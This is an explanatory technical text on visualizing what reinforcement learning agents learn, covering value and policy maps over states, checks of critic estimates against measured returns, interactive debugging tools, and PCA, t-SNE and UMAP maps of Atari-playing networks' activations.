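# Visualizing what reinforcement learning agents learn: policies, value functions and low-dimensional maps

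## Policies, value functions and the four things one can plot

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions by rewarding it for the results. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a building's heating system. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a number, called the *reward*, and a new state. The sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run is a *trajectory*.

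After enough training, the agent has a rule for acting that often works well and that no person wrote. The rule is usually stored in a neural network with a million or more adjustable numbers, and a reader can learn almost nothing from printing them out. So researchers draw pictures of the rule or of what it leads to.

A handful of definitions carry the whole subject. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *return* from step $t$ as the sum of the rewards from then on, each multiplied by a power of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

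$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the quicker route has the higher return. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that.

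The *Bellman equation* ties neighbouring values together. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V_\pi(s')\big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible next states. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over actions.

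### A corridor small enough to read

Murphy illustrates these definitions with a corridor, turned on its side here so that its three cells form a row. A goal lies beyond the right-hand end and an exit beyond the left-hand end. The agent can move left or right. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and entering the goal or the exit ends the run. With γ = 0.9, we can work out the values backwards from the goal. The right cell is worth 1 because one move from it reaches the goal. The middle cell is one step further away, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the left cell is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

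| Cell | Q, moving left | Q, moving right | V, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

This agent is easy to understand because the larger number in each row shows which action it takes, and the difference between the two numbers shows how much worse the other action would be.

Even in this example, the values mean little unless the policy and discount factor are given. If the agent chooses its direction by a fair coin toss at every step, the same three cells are worth about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. If γ is 1, both moves from the middle cell are worth 1 under the best policy, because a detour does not reduce the return, so the values no longer show which way to go.

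A learned value can also differ from the true one. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent starts with a table of zeros and moves each entry towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted best value of the next state. In Murphy's worked run, the first episode fills in the 1 beside the goal, the second fills in the 0.9, and the third fills in the 0.81. A chart drawn after the second episode would still show a value of 0 for the left cell. Nearly every value plot of a trained agent shows estimates like these, and some of them will be wrong.

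### Why a network is harder

A table needs a row for every state. In Atari video games, a common test bed, the state is a picture. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, describes how programmers shrink the 210 × 160 colour screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels to save computation. The network that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists for these games takes four such frames at once, or 28,224 numbers. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits, so no table could hold a row for each one.

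The network computes its Q-values instead of looking them up. Three layers of filters pick out local patterns in the frames, a layer of 512 units combines them, and a final layer gives one Q-value per action. For Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions, *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2015) reports that the network has 1,693,362 adjustable parameters. About 95% of these are weights connecting the last layer of filters to the 512 units.

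Those adjustable numbers are the network's *parameters*. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the units' values while the network processes one input, so they change from frame to frame. A *dimension* is one entry in a list of such numbers. The 512 activations of the large layer make a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and the parameters make a point in a space of 1.7 million.

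No single parameter can be read on its own like the 0.81 in the corridor's table. Each parameter affects the Q-values of many screens, and its effect depends on the other parameters. The outputs also need careful interpretation. *Learning to Play* notes that training on Atari games reduces every change in the score to −1, 0 or +1. A value estimate from such an agent therefore reflects how often and how soon it will score, but does not reflect how many points each success brings.

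### Four objects to plot

Suppose someone wants a picture of an agent anyway. There are four quite different things to draw.

The most direct thing to plot is the network's *outputs over states*: the policy, V or Q, with states along the axes. For the corridor, this is a row of three bars with heights 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The plot shows what the agent would do in a given situation, or what return the network predicts there, and it can include situations the agent never reaches. Saliency maps, heatmaps of how strongly each part of the input affects a chosen output, also belong here because they show how the output varies around a single state.

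*Internal activations* show which situations the network processes in similar ways. A chart of outputs cannot show this, because two screens can produce different activations but receive the same Q-values. Researchers usually record the activations for thousands of screens and reduce each screen's activations to two numbers. The best-known results are maps of game-playing networks made with t-SNE, a method that places points in two dimensions so that near neighbours in the original data tend to stay near.

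One can also plot *behaviour over time*, using trajectories, video clips, graphs of which situation follows which, and the share of time spent in each state. These show what the agent does, but only in the states it visits. If every run in the corridor starts in the right cell, an agent with the best policy steps straight into the goal, so the record of its behaviour contains nothing about the other two cells.

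*Returns over parameters* concern the neighbours of a policy as much as the policy itself. Give the corridor agent a single parameter p, the probability of moving right, the same in every cell. Solving the Bellman equation for the middle cell gives

$$V(\text{middle}) = \frac{0.9\,p^2}{1 - 1.62\,p(1-p)}$$

The curve starts at 0 when p = 0, passes through 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.85 at p = 0.9, and ends at 0.9 when p = 1. It shows how performance would change if the parameters shifted, for instance through one more step of training. Because there is only one parameter here, the curve is the complete return surface. With 1.7 million parameters, a plot can show only a thin slice of the surface, along directions that whoever makes the plot has to choose.

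*A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots surfaces over the parameters of an actor, the network that picks actions, and a critic, the network that estimates future reward. The height of each surface is a training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The actor's loss is computed using a frozen copy of the critic, so a policy with the lowest loss on that surface could still earn little reward if the critic is wrong.

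### Two dimensions on the page, or in the system

Most of these plots are two-dimensional only because paper and screens are. Some systems, however, do have few underlying dimensions. A camera above the corridor might output 28,224 numbers at every step, but only three different images would occur before the run ends, and one number, the distance to the goal, would be enough to distinguish them.

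Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, prove a result of this kind for agents whose states and actions vary smoothly. Under the policies that training produces, the states that such an agent can reach within a short time of a given state lie near a curved surface, or *manifold*, of at most 2d + 1 dimensions, where d is the number of dimensions of the action. This bound does not depend on how many measurements describe the state.

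Intuitively, the agent can push the state only in the directions its actions allow, and training reaches only some of the conceivable policies. The proof assumes an environment without randomness and a very wide two-layer network, and the result holds locally, around one state at a time. Tiwari and colleagues estimated the dimension from recorded runs in four simulated robot tasks, and each estimate fell below the bound. They also built an artificial system with one control and between 3 and 10 state variables. A control signal chosen freely over time could drive this system to any state, but the states that the network policies reached formed a set of at most three dimensions.

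This is good evidence that low-dimensional structure exists, but weak evidence for any particular flat map. The simulated cheetah has six joints to move, so its bound is 13 dimensions. Even a two-dimensional surface can be hard to flatten. The wall of a cylinder has to be cut before it can be laid flat without stretching, and neighbouring points on either side of the cut end up at opposite edges of the sheet.

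Policies may have few dimensions in the same sense. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025) compressed the parameters of many policies into short lists of numbers and found that the environment shaped the result more than the size of the network did. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) used UMAP, a relative of t-SNE, to plot 2,000 learned descriptions of policies for each of several simulated robots. It warned that nearness on the plot reflects local neighbourhoods, not overall distance. By that account, UMAP itself partly causes the gaps between clusters, so a gap may not mark a boundary between two kinds of policy.

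### One decision or a whole policy

Researchers call an explanation *local* if it covers one decision, as in "The agent goes right from the middle cell because 0.9 is more than 0.729", and *global* if it describes the whole policy, as in "The agent always goes right." Much confusion comes from treating one as the other. Even a striking heatmap of one frame is only local evidence, so a global claim needs many frames and some reason to think they are typical.

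*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews over 250 papers and classifies them first by what they explain, then by how. It lists 176 works that explain the policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions, and only 13 that explain particular sequences of steps. These counts add up to 279, but only 238 papers fall squarely within the field, so some are counted more than once.

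Of the 176 works, 88 build a policy that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Another 49 make the description of the environment readable, and 29 summarize the policy, often through selected sequences of behaviour. The remaining 10 use visual analysis, which Saulières calls the least studied way of explaining a policy. Five of these present interactive toolkits, three map the internal states of Atari-playing networks, and two plot measures such as the agent's confidence in its choices.

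Ten is best read as a minimum. The survey counts 32 works on saliency maps separately, under single actions, and puts selected clips under summaries. Its search terms included "explainable" and "transparent" but nothing about visualization. *AutoDOViz* (2023) names five visual tools for reinforcement learning, and two of them, ReLVis and DRLIVE, are missing from the ten. The survey appeared in October 2026 but its selection of papers ends in 2024, so it leaves out newer work such as *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), which looks for phases of movement in the policies of simulated walking robots.

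Only 55 of the 238 papers tested their method in a user study. Most explanation methods, visual or not, were therefore published without evidence that they help people understand an agent.

### Four questions to put to any picture

1. Which states did the authors sample? They may have taken them from the agent's own runs, from random play or from a hand-picked set. A skilled agent seldom gets into trouble, so a map of its own runs will show little of how it behaves there.

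2. What did the picture discard? A bar chart of V for the corridor shows 0.9 for the middle cell and hides the fact that a wrong move there costs 0.171. A flat map of 512 activations drops far more, and the reader cannot see what went.

3. What do the authors claim? "These screens lie close together on the plot" is a statement about a plot. "The network has similar activations for these screens" needs a check in all 512 dimensions. "The network recognizes that the submarine is short of oxygen" is stronger again, and calls for an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the game, the input or the network to see whether the response changes as predicted.

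4. What would refute the claim? Suppose a plot shows values rising towards the goal, and its caption says that the agent moves right because the values are higher there. In many agents a critic estimates the values during training and plays no part in choosing actions afterwards. Overwrite its estimates in the finished agent, and if the agent still moves right, the caption is false.

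## Drawing a value function or policy over the states

The corridor's values fit in a three-row table. Mountain Car, another standard exercise, has far too many states for that, but each state is only two numbers, so a two-dimensional plot can show them all. A car in a valley must reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to climb the hill from a standing start. It has to back up the left slope first and gather speed on the way down. The state is the car's position, from −1.2 to 0.5, and its velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07. The agent can push left, push right or do nothing, and it receives a reward of −1 at each step until the car reaches the top. Without discounting, V(s) is minus the expected number of steps left.

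### The procedure for two variables

1. Lay a grid over the two variables. Fifty values of each give 2,500 points.
2. Feed every point to the network and record V, or the Q-value of each action. If the agent has only a policy network, record its preferred action and the probability of that action.
3. Draw V as a heatmap, with contour lines joining points of equal value. Draw the policy as a second map, with one colour per action, or with arrows if the actions are directions.
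4. Run the agent and plot the states it visits on top of both maps.

Overlaying the agent's runs on the map often changes how readers interpret it the most. Mountain Car runs start near the valley floor at zero velocity, so a successful run spirals outwards and leaves much of the map unvisited. The colours in the unvisited parts show how the network extrapolates, and they don't affect the agent's score as long as it keeps starting in the same place.

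A policy whose map is known in advance is a useful test of the plotting code. *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2017) used a fixed policy for Mountain Car that always pushes in the direction the car is already moving. This policy's action map is two blocks of colour that meet along the line of zero velocity. For value maps, *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023) computed near-optimal Q-values that can serve as a reference. It divided each variable into 1,000 bins and applied the Bellman equation repeatedly over the resulting million cells.

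### Cliffs, ridges, plateaus and jagged edges

Some features of a correct Mountain Car map follow from the physics. At position x, a full push to the right changes the velocity by 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3x) per step. Adding this up from the valley floor to the crest shows that a car crossing the floor needs a speed of about 0.037 to get over the hill in one go. A slower car has to roll back and build up more speed. A correct map should therefore show the value changing steeply around 0.037.

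In a plot of V, a *ridge* is a narrow band of states worth more than the states on either side. It usually marks a route the agent has to stay on. Mountain Car plots often reverse the sign by showing the number of steps left instead of V, and then a ridge marks the worst states.

A *plateau* can have several causes. The agent's choices may make no difference there. The reward may be too far away. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to about 0.00003 of its value, which is too small to see on a colour scale. Training may also never have reached those states, which can make them look better than they are. In Mountain Car, for example, every true value is negative, so estimates that start at 0 are too high. Early in training, the states the car has visited most therefore look worse than those it has never reached.

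A *jagged boundary* between two actions often means that their Q-values are nearly equal, so small errors decide which one the agent picks. It can also come from how the program stores its estimates. DTU's *Week 11*, a course page from the Technical University of Denmark, shows a Mountain Car value map with a grid-like pattern and traces it to tile coding, a method that covers the states with overlapping grids and learns one number per tile. If the jagged edges shrink when we redraw the map on a finer grid, the plot produced them. If they move when we retrain the agent with a different random seed, they came from the training run.

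### When there are more than two variables

Even a robot arm with three joints has six state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with 50 values per variable has 50⁶ points, or about 15.6 billion. A two-dimensional slice shows 2,500 of them, or one in 6.25 million.

At a million points per second, a computer could calculate all the values in under four and a half hours. But a person who looked at one slice per second would need 72 days to see every slice for just one of the 15 possible pairs of axes. Some of the values therefore have to be left out, and there are three common ways to decide which.

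A *slice* varies two variables and fixes the other four. If the policy misbehaves only when the third joint moves fast, a slice with that joint at rest will not show the problem. Fixing the other variables at their averages can produce a state that never occurs. For example, if an agent passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its average position is inside the obstacle. Drawing several slices, with fixed values taken from states the agent visited, is safer.

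An *average* over the other four variables uses the whole grid, but opposite effects cancel. If steering right is better than steering left by 1 point when the obstacle is on the left, and worse by 1 point when it is on the right, the average difference over both cases is 0, and steering appears not to matter on the map. A plain average also includes impossible states. Weighting by state occupancy removes them, but gives rare states almost no weight. For safety questions, I prefer the minimum over the hidden variables to the mean.

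*Small multiples* are rows of little maps, each with different fixed values for the variables not on its axes. Using five values for each of two further variables gives 25 maps and 62,500 points. Two variables are still fixed across all the maps, and the maps don't show what happens between the chosen values. They also need a shared colour scale, or a difference of 1 in one map can look as large as a difference of 100 in the next.

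None of these covers the states between the grid points, which takes a formal proof.

### How much better is the best action?

An action map gives the winner in each state but not the margin. For that, we can plot the gap between the best and second-best Q-values:

$$\Delta(s) = Q(s, a_1) - Q(s, a_2)$$

In the corridor's table, this is the difference between the two Q-values in each row.

By the definition of Q, this gap is how much return an agent loses if it makes one wrong move and then goes back to its policy. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Why?*, from a game in which a taxi collects a passenger on a small grid and loses 1 point per step. In one state, moving south is the best action, but it is only slightly better than moving north or east, because the taxi can simply drive back. The wrong move and the move back lose it 2 points in total, before discounting. The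 gap does not show that the taxi would never arrive if it made the same mistake every time it came back to that square.

A gap of zero is also ambiguous because two actions may be equally good or equally disastrous, so the gap map has to be read alongside the value map. Mishra and colleagues use *criticality* instead, the best Q-value minus the average over all actions. If four actions have Q-values of 10, 10, −100 and −100, the gap is 0 because either of the good actions will do, but the criticality is 55 because a random choice would do much worse on average. Criticality is the better guide to how much the choice matters, while the gap is better for judging how easily the agent's choice might flip.

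### Glyphs that show every action

A *glyph* is a small symbol whose shape and colour represent several numbers. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, by Groß, Klauck and colleagues, uses glyphs to show the Q-values of all actions in every state of Racetrack, a driving game on a grid. The car must reach the goal without hitting a wall. It has nine actions, since it can accelerate by one unit in any of eight directions or keep its velocity. The road is slippery, so an acceleration sometimes fails.

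The simplest of their three designs is a raindrop whose tip and colour show the direction of the chosen action. The second is also a raindrop, but it shows the sum of all the action directions, each weighted by its Q-value. The most detailed design, the *Q-Glyph*, has a central ring for the action of keeping the same velocity and eight spikes around it for the accelerations. Each spike points outwards if its Q-value is positive and inwards if it is negative, and its length shows the magnitude of the Q-value.

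Because the weighted raindrop is an average, opposite directions can cancel out. If left and right are equally good and every other direction is worth 0, the glyph becomes a black circle.

A Racetrack state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. To show all four on the track, Groß and colleagues draw a small glyph for each selected velocity inside each square, in effect small multiples drawn in place. Their largest test covered ten policies at once over 73,326 states (606 squares times 121 velocities). Computing the roughly 733,000 sets of Q-values took 3.2 seconds.

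Rewards in this game run from −100 to 100, and the true Q-values must lie in the same range, but the networks predicted values below −1,500. Groß and colleagues cut the values off at ±100 before drawing them. This keeps ordinary differences visible but hides the places where a network predicts impossible values, which an engineer would surely want to find. The tool can draw the full range instead, but the possible values then take up only about a fifteenth of the scale.

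The glyphs did show one fault that an average score could easily hide. On a maze-shaped track, a policy saved after 70% of training drove the car towards the goal from several squares where the final policy left it standing still. The Q-Glyphs for those squares had barely changed. A car at rest stays at rest if it chooses to keep its velocity, so a tiny change in two nearly equal Q-values was enough to stop it from setting off.

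Twenty people with a background in the subject used the tool to judge policies and find weak regions, and they chose the correct answers 84% of the time. The study included no other tool for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of this accuracy is due to the glyphs.

### Estimated value and measured return

Every map so far shows a network's estimates, and these have often been far from the returns that the agent obtains.

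*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how closely value networks match the true value. It used simulated walking robots trained with PPO and TRPO, two algorithms that train a value network alongside the policy. The value network's training target is its own previous estimate plus a correction from recent rewards, so the network can fit the target well without fitting the true value. On state-action pairs held out from training, the network matched its target closely but was off by about 50% from the true value. On the pairs used in training, both errors were small.

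This is a problem for heatmaps, because nearly every point on a grid is a state the network never trained on. The inaccurate estimates were still useful as a baseline during training, and agents trained without one earned just over a tenth of the reward. An agent's skill is therefore not evidence that its value map is accurate.

Those were small networks from 2018, but the mismatch also appears in language model training. The state is the text so far, each action adds a piece of text, and the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial answer is then the chance that it ends up correct. *VinePPO* (2024) measured this chance by having the model finish each partial answer 256 times, and counted a prediction from PPO's value network as accurate if it was within 0.05 of the measured rate. The network's accuracy rose during training, but only to 65%. When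 used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the network did little better than chance for most of training.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a pattern in these errors, which they call *value flattening*. They took 64 answers to mathematics problems and measured the success rate at 19 points along each, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The measured rate often jumped from one point to the next, while the critic's estimate hardly changed and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. They also found flattening in FrozenLake, a maze with holes in the ice, where they could compare the critic's value map with the true one. When they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's map became smoother and less accurate. Flattening is therefore another possible cause of a plateau.

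Part of their explanation is a short piece of algebra. Every point in an answer of length T has the same training target, the final reward R. If $v_t$ is the estimate at point t and $\bar v$ is the average estimate over the answer, the training loss splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the estimates within the answer, so training penalizes any variation, including correct variation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss would still be lowest at the true values, but the penalty matters because real training stops far short of that. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring points, which share almost all their text, push the network in nearly the same direction.

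Training the critic on three or four well-separated points per answer cut its error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three stages of the answer. The smaller of two models scored 45.6% on mathematics tests, up from 37.6% with the usual method. Three points placed at random gave only 36.6%, so the spacing seems to matter more than the number of points.

*Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) tested agents on control problems with known solutions. It found that the critic's values matched the measured values well overall, and it compared both with the true optimum. This comparison is worth repeating wherever the optimum is known, since a value map can differ from the optimal values either because the critic misjudges the policy or because it correctly judges a suboptimal policy.

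### Plotting estimate against return

The check takes four steps.

1. Choose the states. *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* ran its Mountain Car policy for 10 million steps and drew 500 states at random from the second half. If the claim covers states the agent rarely visits, add some of those.
2. Restart the simulator from each state and run the policy many times. Use the same rewards and discount factor as in training, and average the returns. The Mountain Car study averaged 1,000 returns.
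3. Plot one dot per state, with the measured return on the horizontal axis and the network's estimate on the vertical axis. Add error bars and the diagonal where the two are equal.
4. Go back to the map and colour each state by the estimate minus the measured return, to see where the errors are.

Dots above the diagonal are overestimates. A horizontal band of dots means the estimate stays the same while the true value changes, which is value flattening. A curve that rises steadily but bends away from the diagonal is less serious, because the network still ranks the states correctly.

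Precise measurements need many runs. If the true success rate is one half, 256 runs leave a margin of about ±0.06, so even a perfect estimate would count as wrong about one time in nine by the standard in *VinePPO*. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used 2,048 runs for each of 256 state-action pairs, more than half a million in all.

A cheaper check uses the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, which measures how far neighbouring estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation:

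$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

*A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* plots the TD error against the state to find regions where the value estimates are unsettled. A large error is worth investigating, but a small one is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, a critic that always outputs 0.5 has a TD error of exactly 0 at every step but the last, even though its output can't distinguish one step from another.

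### Interactive tools and the questions they answer

Several tools, each suited to different questions, link such plots so that clicking on a state in one brings it up in the others.

PolicyExplainer, a tool by Mishra and colleagues, answers questions about why an agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another, and when it takes a given action. It trains a decision tree to imitate the policy and answers with the tree's rules. In one example, a robot that can carry two boxes always carries one, and the tool shows that it picks up a box only when its hands are empty. The tree agrees with the policy on at least 99% of states, but the rules still describe the tree, not the policy itself. The method also needs states made of features that people understand, so it can't be used on raw images.

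*Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes Vizarel, a tool that helps users see which experiences go with large errors in the value estimate. It draws the agent's stored experiences as a map and enlarges the points with a high TD error. The user can then open the run that a point came from. In an example with a simulated cheetah, Deshpande and colleagues interpret widely varying TD errors as a sign that the critic overestimates. That is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require comparing the critic's estimates with measured returns.

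He, Lee and colleagues (2020) built *DynamicsExplorer* to study how a learned policy behaves when the physics changes. Their policy controls a robot that tilts a maze to roll a ball to the centre. They trained it in simulation, where quantities such as friction may differ from their real values. The tool groups hundreds of test runs by the ball's path, relates failures to the physics settings, and compares the network's activations in successful and failed runs.

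RLInspect (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) helps users check whether training is going well by tracking which states the agent has explored, how much its policy changes, the size of the training updates and how much the rewards vary. Its confidence measure should be read with caution because it depends on the scale of the rewards. The measure turns Q-values into probabilities and reports how far they are from an even split, and Kalra and colleagues argue that it should approach 1 as training converges. For the corridor's middle cell, with correct Q-values of 0.729 and 0.9, it is about 0.005. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 raises this to almost exactly 1, although the agent behaves the same. In their main example, Kalra and colleagues blame a drop in performance on updates that shrank to almost nothing in episodes 666 to 672, but the agent's confidence had already been falling since episode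 650.

*ORCAID* (2026) approximates a policy by dividing the states into regions, each with its own linear formula for the action. The user can pose a simulated hopping robot by hand and immediately see which region the pose falls in and which formula applies there. This makes it easy to try states that the agent would never reach by itself.

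## Mapping a network's internal states in two dimensions

A heatmap over states needs two meaningful variables for its axes, and no two pixels of an Atari screen would be useful ones. But the network computes every Q-value from the 512 activations of its last hidden layer, so we can map these activations instead. We try to place screens with similar activations close together on the page.

### From a running agent to a map

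1. Run the trained agent and save the screens it meets, with the time, action, Q-values and reward for each.
2. Record the activations of one layer for every screen. The last hidden layer is the usual choice because the outputs depend on nothing else. This gives a table with one row per screen and one column per unit.
3. Use PCA to shorten each row, often to about 50 numbers. This saves time and removes some noise.
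4. Use t-SNE or UMAP to turn each row into two coordinates, and plot them.
5. Colour the points by estimated value. Then colour them again by action, by time and by features of the game, such as the position of a ball.
6. Open screens from each cluster, compare them, and write a description of the cluster that someone else could test on new screens.

The first step limits all the others because, as Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) point out in *VISITOR*, someone testing an agent can choose only the starting states, whereas someone testing an image classifier can choose every test image. The policy and the environment produce the rest of the agent's states. Their tool, also called VISITOR, maps observations and activations together, so a user can look for states that look alike on screen but produce different activations. It shows similarity between activations rather than individual values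 because the experts the team interviewed expected to learn little from reading those values.

### What PCA keeps

*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, finds the directions in which the data vary most. Write $h_i$ for the activations on screen i and $\bar h$ for their average over all n screens. PCA starts from the covariance matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$$

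The eigenvectors of this matrix are the *principal components*. They are perpendicular to each other, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it. Projecting the data onto the two components with the largest variance gives a two-dimensional map. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) notes that no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more of the variance.

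The share of variance that two components keep depends heavily on the data. In examples from de Bodt and colleagues, two components kept 49% of the variance for mouse brain cells, 6.6% for Wikipedia paragraphs and 5.8% for human genotypes. Even the genotype plot was informative, because its axes ran between groups with African, South Asian, East Asian and European ancestry.

Unlike the other methods, PCA is guaranteed never to increase the distance between two points, because dropping perpendicular directions can only shorten it. Points that are far apart on a PCA plot are therefore far apart in the data, but points that are close together on the plot may still be far apart in the directions it leaves out.

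### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

t-SNE gives up on distances and tries to preserve neighbours. In the form that Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out, it first converts the distances from each point i into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|h_i-h_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The user sets a *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts each point's width $\sigma_i$ until its shares are spread over about that many points. Points in crowded regions therefore get smaller widths than isolated points. Averaging the two directions gives one *affinity* per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

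On the page, where point i has the position $y_i$, the affinity follows a different curve with a longer tail:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

The program moves the points to make the two sets of affinities agree, by minimizing

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each pair's term is weighted by $p_{ij}$, so separating two close neighbours adds a lot to the sum, while getting the distance between two remote points wrong adds little. The gap between two clusters on a t-SNE map is therefore a poor measure of how different they are. The sum also has many local minima, so different starting arrangements can produce different maps.

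UMAP works in much the same way. It builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones, and then looks for a two-dimensional arrangement of the points with similar links. De Bodt and colleagues describe both methods as systems of forces in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes its clusters tighter and widens the gaps between them.

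### Tunnels, oxygen and ghosts

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) carried out the founding study of this kind, *Graying the black box*. They analysed deep Q-networks (DQNs), the type of Atari network described above, on three games. They recorded 120,000 states with 512 activations each, reduced these to 50 dimensions with PCA and ran a fast version of t-SNE on the result. They also wrote programs to extract features from the screens, such as the ball's position or the number of lives left. Users of their tool can click on a point to see its screen, then step forwards or backwards through the game.

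In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above it and destroys many bricks with little risk of being lost. On the map, three clusters contained screens from the digging stage, which differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered this region, it stayed there until it finished the tunnel. The estimated value rose as the agent cleared bricks from the tunnel and peaked when the tunnel opened. The agent then moved to four other clusters, which differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks.

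One of those four clusters existed because of a bug in the emulator, which sometimes let the ball through a tunnel that still had bricks in it. These screens formed their own cluster, and the network assigned them high values. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network represents how the game unfolds as well as what it looks like. That is plausible, but the ball's position above the wall is also visible in the pixels.

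Colouring the map by time showed that when the agent had nearly cleared a wall, it kept returning to the same few states because the ball had settled into a loop that hit no bricks. A map supports this kind of claim well because anyone can confirm it by watching the game.

The Seaquest map mainly separated screens by whether oxygen was high or low and by whether the submarine had picked up a diver. The diver matters because the submarine loses a life if it surfaces without one. With a diver aboard, the agent kept shooting until its oxygen ran low, then surfaced to refill. Without one, it rose to just below the surface and kept shooting as the oxygen ran out.

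The separate clusters for divers show that the network's activations differ when the agent has a diver aboard, but the agent made little use of this difference. It never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six, and having one aboard did not raise its value estimates. It scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for expert players.

In Pacman, the clusters corresponded to the number of bricks left to eat, and the agent collected the four corner bonuses in a fixed order. A bonus box worth 100 points sometimes appeared, but the network assigned low values to screens that showed it. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the training rule that caps every reward at 1. They also found that the first screens of a game, which the program pads with blank frames, formed separate zones with wrong value estimates. Both findings suggest specific changes to the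 training set-up that a developer could test.

Zahavy and colleagues argue that this grouping of states explains why DQNs succeed. The maps alone can't establish that, and some of their structure has simpler explanations. In a DQN, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 512 activations plus a constant. Two screens with nearly equal activations must therefore have nearly equal Q-values, so we should expect smooth bands of colour on a value-coloured map of any such network, even an untrained one. Consecutive frames are also almost identical, so each game tends to appear as a thread of neighbouring points.

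### Games whose scenery changes

Atari games reuse the same few scenes. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) point out in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* that this makes it hard to tell whether screens cluster because they mean the same thing to the agent or because they look the same. They used Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels automatically, so that two screens can require the same move even if their scenery is quite different.

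Zhang and colleagues first trained an agent with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game, and collected nearly 25,000 states, replacing one action in five with a random one to make the states more varied. A t-SNE map of the agent's activations had no clear clusters. The map for their own modified agent had many small clusters, but the arrangement of the clusters changed drastically when they used half the states or a different random seed.

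The modified agent has a small extra network that turns its activations into two coordinates, and another component that assigns each point to the nearest of eight cluster centres. Both train together with the policy, which receives the cluster number as an input. After training, a given screen always maps to the same point. The agents scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents.

The resulting clusters were easy to describe. In Ninja, where the agent jumps between ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right, one cluster contained the approach to a higher ledge and another contained the final run to the mushroom. Fifteen people watched clips sorted by cluster, and ten of them rated each game. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the clips in a cluster showed a consistent skill and that the clips matched the cluster's description. Average ratings were between 4.10 and 4.36.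 These may be too high, because the raters saw the descriptions and had no randomly sorted clips for comparison.

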